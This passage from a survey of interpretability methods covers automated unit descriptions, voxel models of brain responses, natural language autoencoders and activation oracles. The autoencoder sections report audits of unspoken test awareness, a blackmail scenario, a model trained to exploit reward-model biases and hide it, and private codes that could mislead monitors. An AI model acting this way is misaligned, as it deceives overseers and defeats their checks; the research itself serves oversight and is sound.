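Models can meet this standard. Chen cut new passages at random positions, so the strongest activation could be anywhere in a passage. Predictions by Jev, the decision model from the chess experiment, had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual activations when it used the right descriptions and 0.01 when it used shuffled ones. The best rule based only on a token's position reached 0.015. Chen recommends cutting benchmark passages this way, placing marks in both kinds of passage by the same rule, and reporting beside each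 score the best result obtained without the description. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting how well the predictions rank tokens within a passage.

These checks keep the test from giving away the answer, but the description "European cities" could still pass for a unit that responds only to Paris, because random passages seldom mention London. The non-activating passages also have to include near misses, which Paulo and colleagues suggest taking from passages that activate latents with similar directions. If every non-activating passage mentioned another European city, the description's detection accuracy would fall from 98% to 50%.

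A test should report precision and recall separately, because a description can score perfectly on one and poorly on the other. The passages that activate the unit should include some that activate it only weakly. Testing a claim about how the unit affects the model's output requires intervening on the unit. Huang and colleagues did much of this in 2023, but their approach takes more work than computing a single automated score.

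### Grading agents that interpret models

Agents that run their own experiments are harder to grade, because they produce longer explanations and there are no known correct answers to check them against. One solution is to compare their results with published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six studies of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. Most of the components were attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another.

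An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 studied each component, using about 14 tool calls on average, and GPT-5 matched its explanations to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model when it read a fixed set of results and answered once.

Some of the disagreements seemed to come from errors in the published answers. One study had described a head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

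Some of the agreement may have come from Claude's memory. One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude could list the heads involved and what each one does without running any experiments. To see whether it relied on this knowledge, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude did use the results. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude remembered the answers or because it could still make out the pattern.

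Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's predictions. They measured this effect for every pair of heads, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it puts interchangeable heads together. For the task about Mary and John in GPT-2, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The test checks only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but misdescribed their job would score as well as one that described it correctly.

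## Explaining models of the brain's response to language

Text modules can also exist outside language models. For example, neuroscientists fit models that predict how strongly one small part of a person's brain will respond to the words the person is hearing. A language model can describe such a model in the same way as it describes an artificial neuron. The description is then the scientific result, because the aim is to find out what each part of the brain responds to.

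### From a brain scan to a text module

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after brain cells become active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes about 2.6 millimetres wide in most of the experiments below, and records a value for each one every two seconds.

For SASC's brain experiment, Singh and colleagues used recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They ran the transcripts through LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion parameters, and fitted a linear model to each voxel:

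$$\hat B_v(t) = \sum_{d \in \{2,4,6,8\}} w_{v,d}^{\top}\, h(t-d)$$

Here $\hat B_v(t)$ is the predicted response of voxel $v$ at time $t$, $h(t-d)$ contains LLaMA's activations for the words heard $d$ seconds earlier, and the weights $w_{v,d}$ come from fitting the model to the recordings. The delays account for how slowly blood oxygen changes. The fitted model is a text module because it returns a predicted response for any text, but nobody can interpret its thousands of weights.

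Suppose an explainer model describes one of these fitted models as responding to "food preparation". Most readers will conclude that this part of the brain responds to food preparation. Three claims are involved, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The sentence describes the fitted model. | Run the fitted model on new text about food preparation. |
| The fitted model describes the voxel. | Compare its predictions with the voxel's responses to held-out stories. |
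| The voxel responds to food preparation. | Scan the person again with new text about food preparation. |

An explanation can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose the voxel responds to families, and the stories mention cooking mostly in family scenes. The fitted model may then learn to respond to cooking. It will predict the voxel's response to held-out stories well if they contain similar scenes, and "food preparation" will correctly describe the model but not the voxel.

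Correlations within language can mislead researchers in other ways too. In the *eLife* commentary *Language Models*, Antonello discusses recordings in which the brain seems to represent words the listener has not yet heard. This may happen just because neighbouring words are related, as "happy" and "birthday" are. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) similarly argue that language models predict brain responses well because they capture many properties of language. The models' success does not show that the brain also works by predicting the next word.

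### A smooth map from lists of words

Singh and colleagues first tried to describe voxels with iPrompt, their search for readable prompts. They used brain recordings from one person listening to about two hours of autobiographical stories. For each voxel, they listed the 15 words for which its fitted model predicted the strongest response. The list for the best-predicted voxel included "cardboard", "copper", "edges" and "wire". iPrompt then searched for a one-token category to complete a sentence saying that all 15 words belonged together. Across the 15 best-predicted voxels, the most common categories were material, color, surface, text and fabric.

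To map a category such as "material", the researchers gave GPT-J the word list of each of the 10,000 best-predicted voxels and recorded the probability it assigned to that category. Neighbouring voxels had similar probabilities, even though the researchers had fitted each voxel separately and never used its position. The variance between neighbours was much lower than with the values shuffled across the map.

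The smoothness is evidence that the word lists reflect the recordings and not just quirks of the method. It is much weaker evidence that "material" is the right category. Singh and colleagues point out that smoothness is expected, because nearby parts of the brain are connected and fMRI blurs their signals together. Neighbouring voxels therefore have similar fitted models and similar word lists, so almost anything computed from those lists will vary smoothly. A map of the words' average length might well be smooth too.

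### Describing 1,500 fitted models

Singh and colleagues could also use SASC to test whether a description fitted the model. They chose 1,500 voxels, 500 from each of the three people, whose fitted models were varied and fairly accurate. For example, SASC summarised "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake" as "food preparation". *LaVCa* (2025) describes voxels in the visual cortex in a similar way, using the images that best match each one.

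Text written to fit the descriptions raised the fitted models' output by an average of 1.27 standard deviations over unrelated text, compared with 1.77 for the BERT factors. This tests only the first claim, because it did not measure brain responses. How well a model predicted its voxel was also almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how well SASC could describe the model, so a good description does not indicate that the model is accurate.

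The descriptions for the brain concerned social and physical topics more often than those for BERT did. These topics included relationships, communication, family and movement. This agrees with earlier research, which found that voxels differ mainly in whether they respond to social or physical concepts. However, the BERT factors came from encyclopedia text and the voxel models from stories about people's lives, so some of the contrast may be due to the difference in text.

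Singh and colleagues also tested the descriptions directly against the brain recordings, by measuring how similar each passage of the three held-out stories was to a voxel's description and correlating this similarity with the voxel's response. The average rank correlation was 0.033, which is clearly above zero but far below the fitted models' average correlation of 0.35. The stories are only a weak test of a description, because a short phrase such as "food preparation" matches very little of their text.

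### Writing stories to test an explanation

A better test uses text that contains plenty of the concept. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, brought the same three people back to the scanner for this purpose. Their method, generative causal testing, has four steps:

1. SASC, now using GPT-4, writes an explanation for each of 500 fitted models per person.
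2. The researchers fit a second model to each voxel using activations from a different language model, OPT. The voxel's stability score is the correlation between the two models' predictions for short phrases. From the 40 most stable voxels, the researchers pick 17 with varied explanations.
3. GPT-4 writes a story with one paragraph about each of the 17 explanations.
4. The person reads the story in the scanner at about the speed of speech. The researchers then compare each voxel's response to its own paragraph with its response to the others.

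The result for voxel $v$ is

$$d_v = \bar r_{v,v} - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j \neq v} \bar r_{v,j}$$

where $\bar r_{v,j}$ is the voxel's average response during the paragraph written for voxel $j$.

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph. If the explanations had been worthless, about half would have done so by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations and was statistically significant in each person. Antonello and colleagues estimate that even a perfect explanation would typically produce an increase of only 0.4 to 0.7, given how noisy the recordings are. The original stories were spoken and the new ones were read, so the explanations carried over from listening to reading. In a check with one person, spoken versions of the new stories worked slightly less well.

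This is evidence for the third claim, but the explanation may not account for the whole effect, because the researchers also told GPT-4 to include key phrases that had excited the fitted model. Other voxels that had the same explanation but were not the source of the phrases provide a fairer test. Their responses also rose, by 0.14 on average.

The test also cannot show that an explanation is at the right level of generality. Voxels often responded to paragraphs written for related explanations, such as "directions" and "locations". The explanation "birthdays" passed the test, but Antonello and colleagues doubt that the brain has an area for birthdays and think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

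### Why some explanations failed

The clearest comparison between the fitted models and the brain comes from the person who read six stories, while the others read two. The table shows some of this person's 17 voxels, with increases given in standard deviations.

| Explanation | Increase predicted by the fitted model | Increase measured in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
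| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Time | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |

The paragraph about surprise raised the fitted model's predicted response, as it should if the explanation describes that model correctly, but the voxel's measured response fell. A language model also confirmed that the paragraphs matched their explanations. Antonello and colleagues therefore attribute most of the failures to the fitted models. Of the three claims, the first held but the second did not.

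Voxels with higher stability scores tended to respond better, so the score helps to predict which explanations will hold up. But it can miss mistakes that both models make, because they learn from the same recordings. For example, if cooking and families always occur together in the stories, both models can mistake a response to one for a response to the other.

Another problem is that many voxels respond to more than one thing. To measure this, the researchers predicted each voxel's response from the answer to one yes-or-no question about the text, choosing the best of 606 questions. The average correlation was 0.056, compared with 0.104 for the full model. When they wrote paragraphs for two explanations of the same voxel, usually only one worked.

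### Telling brain regions apart

Antonello and colleagues also tested whole regions that neuroscientists had already studied. In one person, all eight regions responded significantly to the paragraphs written for them. Some explanations matched what was known, such as "body parts" for a region that responds to bodies. But the explanation for the occipital face area was "personal growth and reflection". That region did respond more to such text, but few people would conclude that processing it is the region's function.

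The retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area all respond to places, and each responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. The researchers therefore looked for explanations that excited one region but not its neighbours, and told GPT-4 to leave out competing concepts. In one person, "location names" singled out the retrosplenial cortex and "unappetizing foods" the parahippocampal place area, but "spatial positioning and directions" excited all three. In a second person, the method separated all three regions. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* states that the method "teased the three apart", but it did so in only one of these two people.

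The right explanation of a brain region depends on the question. For the parahippocampal place area, "unappetizing foods" correctly names something that distinguishes it from two similar regions, but the original explanation, "scenes and settings", better describes what usually excites it.

The researchers then searched the prefrontal cortex for small regions that nobody had described. They kept candidates with stable explanations in four categories: dialogue, clock times, measurements, and one person noticing another. The matching text produced a significant response in 47 of 73 candidates in one person and 21 of 128 in the other. The candidates must overlap heavily, because the first person's initial 582 averaged 1,019 voxels each, or about 590,000 in total, and Singh and colleagues report roughly 90,000 voxels for each person's whole cortex. Even so, several of the categories appeared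 in similar places in both people.

Some neuroscientists think the five main regions of the brain's language network all do the same thing. Antonello and colleagues looked for text that would excite one of these regions while suppressing the others, and found none in either of two people. How strongly this supports the theory depends on whether the method would have detected a real difference. The method had detected a difference between the place areas in one person but missed it in the other.

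The language regions may also differ in a way mostly unrelated to topic. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) predicted voxel responses from SAE latents and from surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words are under a language model. Surprisal alone predicted responses in one frontal language region about as well as surprisal and latents together, but adding the latents significantly improved predictions in the temporal regions. Paragraphs about different topics would probably not reveal this difference.

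### Building the model out of readable parts

Recent studies fit a readable model from the start instead of translating an unreadable one into words. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) turns theories into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the input mention time?" A language model answers the questions for each piece of a story, and a linear model predicts each voxel's response from the answers. There is then little need to test whether the explanation describes the model, because the questions are part of the model, but the language model still has to answer them correctly.

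With 35 questions, this model predicted fMRI responses about as well as a language model's activations did. It did less well on recordings from electrodes placed on the brain. A reviewer of the study, writing in *Open reviews* (2026), accepts the main result but doubts that the questions explain what voxels do. One objection is that other combinations of the same questions would predict equally well. Let $a$ be 1 when a text mentions people and $b$ be 1 when it mentions a journey, and suppose a voxel's predicted response is $3a + b$. This can also be written as

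$$3a + b = 2(a+b) + (a-b)$$

In the first version, the voxel appears to respond mainly to people, while the second gives most weight to people and journeys together. The two versions make identical predictions, so accuracy cannot show which description is closer to what the brain represents.

Studies that use SAE latents have the same difficulty, but researchers can check the labels against earlier brain research. Before looking at the SAE results in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used three earlier research programmes to predict which of five brain regions would respond to which of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. The observed pattern had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted one. This suggests that the latents capture real differences between regions, although neuroscientists already expected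 those differences.

Lepori and colleagues used latents to look for a new response pattern in brain scans of eight people who had each heard 200 sentences. They studied voxels that responded reliably to language but fit neither of two known patterns, which track how hard a sentence is to process and how abstract it is. One group of 32 such voxels shared a set of latents related to people, emotions and pronouns. They then searched other voxels for the same profile and found it clearly in five of the eight people. In those five, 80% of the matching voxels lay in an area that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds, although the search had not used location.

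The labels still needed care, because two of the latents that most often predicted responses in the language network tracked only the number of tokens in a sentence. Lepori and colleagues also had no separate scan to locate the area for thinking about other minds in these participants. They leave writing new sentences that target chosen voxels to future work, so the third claim remains untested for the voxels that seem to respond to people.

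## Translating a model's internal activations into text

A unit description covers one component of a network across many texts. Other methods describe in words the information carried by the whole activation vector that the subject model computes at one layer while processing one token. For example, the unit description "mentions of prizes" describes when a latent is active in any text. A translation of one activation from the middle of an e-mail might state that the message is an advertisement, that the next word is probably "prize" and that the model represents the message as a possible scam.

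A reader can check the first of these claims against the e-mail and the second against the model's output. The third is the most valuable because it may appear nowhere else, but it is also the hardest to check. Researchers can test a description of a unit on held-out data, because the description predicts how the unit will respond to new text. A translation describes a single vector, and nobody has an independent list of what that vector contains. Some researchers therefore train a model to write text from which another model can rebuild the vector. Others train the translating model on questions whose answers they already know.

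### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A team at Anthropic took the first approach in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of latents with English text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the subject model:

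1. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The researchers insert the activation at a marked place in the prompt, as if it were a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the text, and a simple learned function turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.
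3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close estimate. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to make better estimates from the text.

Training reduces the squared error $\mathcal{L}$, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

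Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

Suppose a prize offer produces the activation (1, 0) and an invoice produces (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the text "prize" and (0.28, 0.96) for "invoice", each squared error is 0.08, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

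An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They fine-tuned both copies on these guesses, paired with the real activations. Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, so the NLA begins by imitating descriptions of text. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to the writing style it had learned from the guesses.

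### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They ran five tests where they knew some of what the activations should contain. The explanations recovered more of this information as training went on, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus NLA improved from 83% to 86%.

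The researchers expect that a language model reading the original text would do well on all five tests. The tests therefore compare stages of training and do not show that an NLA finds information that is missing from the text. Reconstruction quality did not predict which NLA would do best. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE and the best results on four of the five tests, although the three subject models differ too much for a clean comparison.

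### Case studies from the audit of Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before release. The second and third cases in the table come from that audit, and two others come from further experiments on the same model.

| Behaviour | What the explanations suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". | It plans the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the second line. | Changing the plan to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time. |
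| An early version answers an English message in Russian. | It treats the user as a Russian speaker long before it replies. | The training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. |
| The model reports the correct answer, 491, after a rigged tool returns 492. | It had already worked out 491 and used that. | A trace of how latents influenced the answer showed 491 outweighing the tool's result. |
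| Asked for an odd number, the model gives an even one after reading that even numbers earn a reward. | It knows about the reward. | Changing "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers more common. |

The language case has the strongest support, because the explanations led the researchers to faulty training data that they could inspect without an NLA. In the first and last cases, they edited the explanation, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This shows that the edited text can influence the output, but it does not establish what the original activation meant.

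Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the vector added in the reward experiment carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The model's original state could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

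#### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Models may behave differently if they recognise a safety test, and they do not always mention that they have recognised it. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. The rate of aware responses exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never voiced suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

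The measured rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose or fell as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would pass the same checks. One explanation counted as showing awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which suggests that the model recognised the format but is little evidence of what it concluded.

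The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model voiced it, partly because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a long response.

### Finding a hidden objective

The auditing benchmark used a version of Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the root cause of the model's behavior, which was that it had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

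Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". But the NLA did not help agents find more of the model's odd habits. It also did not help when agents could search only the early training documents, because they found the fictional study almost immediately.

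The choice of layer mattered too. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

The verbalizer was a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. When it named the study, it may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. An auditor may not care, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way, but the difference matters for the claim that the text translates the activation.

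### Good reconstruction and true text

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language announcement of the method, states that an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. False explanations can also meet this criterion. In the toy example, suppose the verbalizer writes "invoice" for the prize offer and "prize" for the invoice, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. Both explanations are false, but the FVE is still 0.84.

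Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general case. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any reversible rule for replacing one text with another. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, the reconstruction is unchanged:

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

A person who reads the new text as ordinary English will draw different conclusions from it, so even a perfect reconstruction score does not guarantee that the text is true when read that way. The proof does not show that training produces such a code, which would have to be tested by experiment.

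An explanation in ordinary English can also be wrong about an activation's role even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that the state is active on words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to locate the activation. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction.

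#### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about the text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention.

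False claims tended to be related to the text, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

In a replication, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested the effect of a false warm start. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses about the text and the other from deliberately false ones.

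| Warm start | FVE after training | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the more truthful NLA's claims less accurate. Both NLAs usually named the last token correctly, even when the rest of the description was made up, which may explain much of the similarity in reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which was about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

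Training removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every guess, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Their model and dataset were small, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

False details can help the reconstructor. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post on LessWrong, reports that about 90% of the specific details in one NLA's explanations were false, but that the names among them carried most of the information for reconstruction. If the verbalizer writes "James" where the text had "Mike", the wrong name still indicates that the text is about a man with a common English name, which brings the estimate closer than no name would.

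*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims by changing the reward. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model judge checked the claims against the text and rewarded the true ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Using the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague. Because the judge can only check claims about the text, the reward does not directly correct false claims about what the model being explained is thinking.

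#### Private codes

In early experiments without the warm start, some of Anthropic's NLAs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs showed little sign of this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order, but a code that swaps meanings might survive them, because "facture" could lead the reconstructor to the prize vector just as "invoice" did.

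Denamganaï tested for such conventions by having the reconstructor from a different NLA read the explanations. For an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did as well as the NLA's own at distinguishing true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For one trained on Gemma 3 12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better on some of the tests, so that NLA had apparently developed some private conventions.

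### What a reader can learn from the explanations

Denamganaï also measured how much the explanations help someone who reads them at face value. For each of roughly 95 conversations per subject model, a language model wrote a short true account and altered one or two claims in it to make false rivals. A second model, the judge, read the NLA's explanation and tried to pick the true account. Its score was the average share of rivals that the true account outranked. Some accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï subtracted the score that the judge got with shuffled evidence:

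$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

With a floor of 0.60, for instance, a score of 0.65 is a gain of 12.5%. When the judge read the explanations, its gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation instead. The explanations were much better for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen, depending on how they were used. Denamganaï had predicted this pattern because training never requires the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false account.

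These accounts concern facts that anyone can look up in the conversation. A second experiment tested for something that can't be determined from the conversation, namely whether a hint had changed the subject model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï checked this by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

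In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with behaviour that had not been planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in 1 of 30. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an NLA or an SAE than from reading the conversation alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

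Bazzani and Mossing obtained a more favourable result by looking for knowledge that a model has but does not report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations therefore revealed information that direct questions did not. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either input, so an auditor with a stronger model would have needed the NLA less here.

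Their experiments also show that better reconstruction during ordinary training does not always make the explanations more useful. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the explanations became less informative about a book's period and about how the model was solving a mathematical problem.

The computation required limits all these uses. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

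### Training a model to answer questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on known answers instead of reconstruction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to build the training data. A language model writes an instruction that gives the subject model some property, along with a question about that property and the answer. For example, the instruction might be to talk like a pirate, and the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" Researchers record the subject model's activations as it processes the instruction or a conversation that follows it. They then fine-tune another model to answer the question from the activations.

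Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a more general tool. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words before or after an activation, for about a million examples in total. The resulting model, an Activation Oracle, receives a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question. After its second layer, the activation at each placeholder changes from $h$ to

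$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $v$ is the subject model's activation. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, whichever layer or model it came from.

The main tests used subject models with secrets that researchers had trained into them. Twenty models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. Other models had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people and then received a prompt that gave only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for open models answered questions about the person's favourite food and similar facts correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These figures are low, but the answers did not appear in the prompt.

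#### Answers that come from the text

Tests with secrets matter because an oracle can pass easier tests without learning anything about the subject model. It may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA model that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and Llama scored the same when it read only the text and the question. With Ministral 8B, reading the text scored 68% and reading the activations scored 61%.

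The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LatentQA's on most of the tasks. In another experiment, they gave the explainer knowledge that the subject model lacked, and the explainer often answered from its own knowledge.

One way to control for text inversion is to give identical text to models that conceal different words, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does. Copying the text cannot reveal which word a model is hiding, because the text is the same for all of them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has an NLA describe the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of the original. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. On a harder task, detecting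 that fine-tuning had made a model broadly harmful, the method did better than a black-box method but worse than the best specialised methods.

#### Questions as a source of error

An auditor can ask an oracle a specific question, but the oracle may use the question to guess the answer. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it could easily make up a "yes". An NLA explanation that mentions Russian without prompting is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simply rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percentage points. *Activation Oracles* reports that its models often guess wrong and have not learned to express uncertainty.

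Neither activation oracles nor NLA explanations are clearly more informative overall. In Denamganaï's test of true and altered accounts, a judge gained 19% from reading an oracle's answer to one general request, in the same range as the gain from NLA explanations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and input from several layers, but predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better task that needs no labelled answers.

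### Models that explain their own computations

In most of these methods, the explainer starts as a copy of the subject model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether this gives it an advantage. Their "privileged access" hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model with the same training. They trained explainers on three tasks, using the results of established methods as the correct answers:

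- Describe what kind of text activates an SAE latent.
- Predict how the output changes when activations from one prompt replace those in another. If activations from "Rome is the capital of" go into "Paris is the capital of", the answer might change from France to Italy.
- Predict whether and how the answer to a multiple-choice question changes when someone removes a hint such as "Hint: B".

On the second task, Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly in 64% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's in 54%. On the third, the figures were 83% and 58%. Without training, Qwen scored 5% on the second task and 9% on the third. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half.

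The first task, which used Llama-3.1-8B as the subject model, lets us examine more closely where the advantage comes from. The table's second column shows how closely the explainers' descriptions of latents matched the reference labels. The third shows how well their descriptions of whole activation vectors predicted where similar activations occur. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Explainer | Latents | Whole activations |
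|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random conversion at first | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The subject model explained itself better than the much larger 70B model explained it. Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the subject model, did equally well, so the explainer does not have to be the subject model itself. The 70B model uses longer activation vectors, so it needs a learned conversion to read those of the 8B model. When the researchers first trained this conversion to align the two models' activations, the 70B model closed most of the gap on latents and more than half of it on whole activations.

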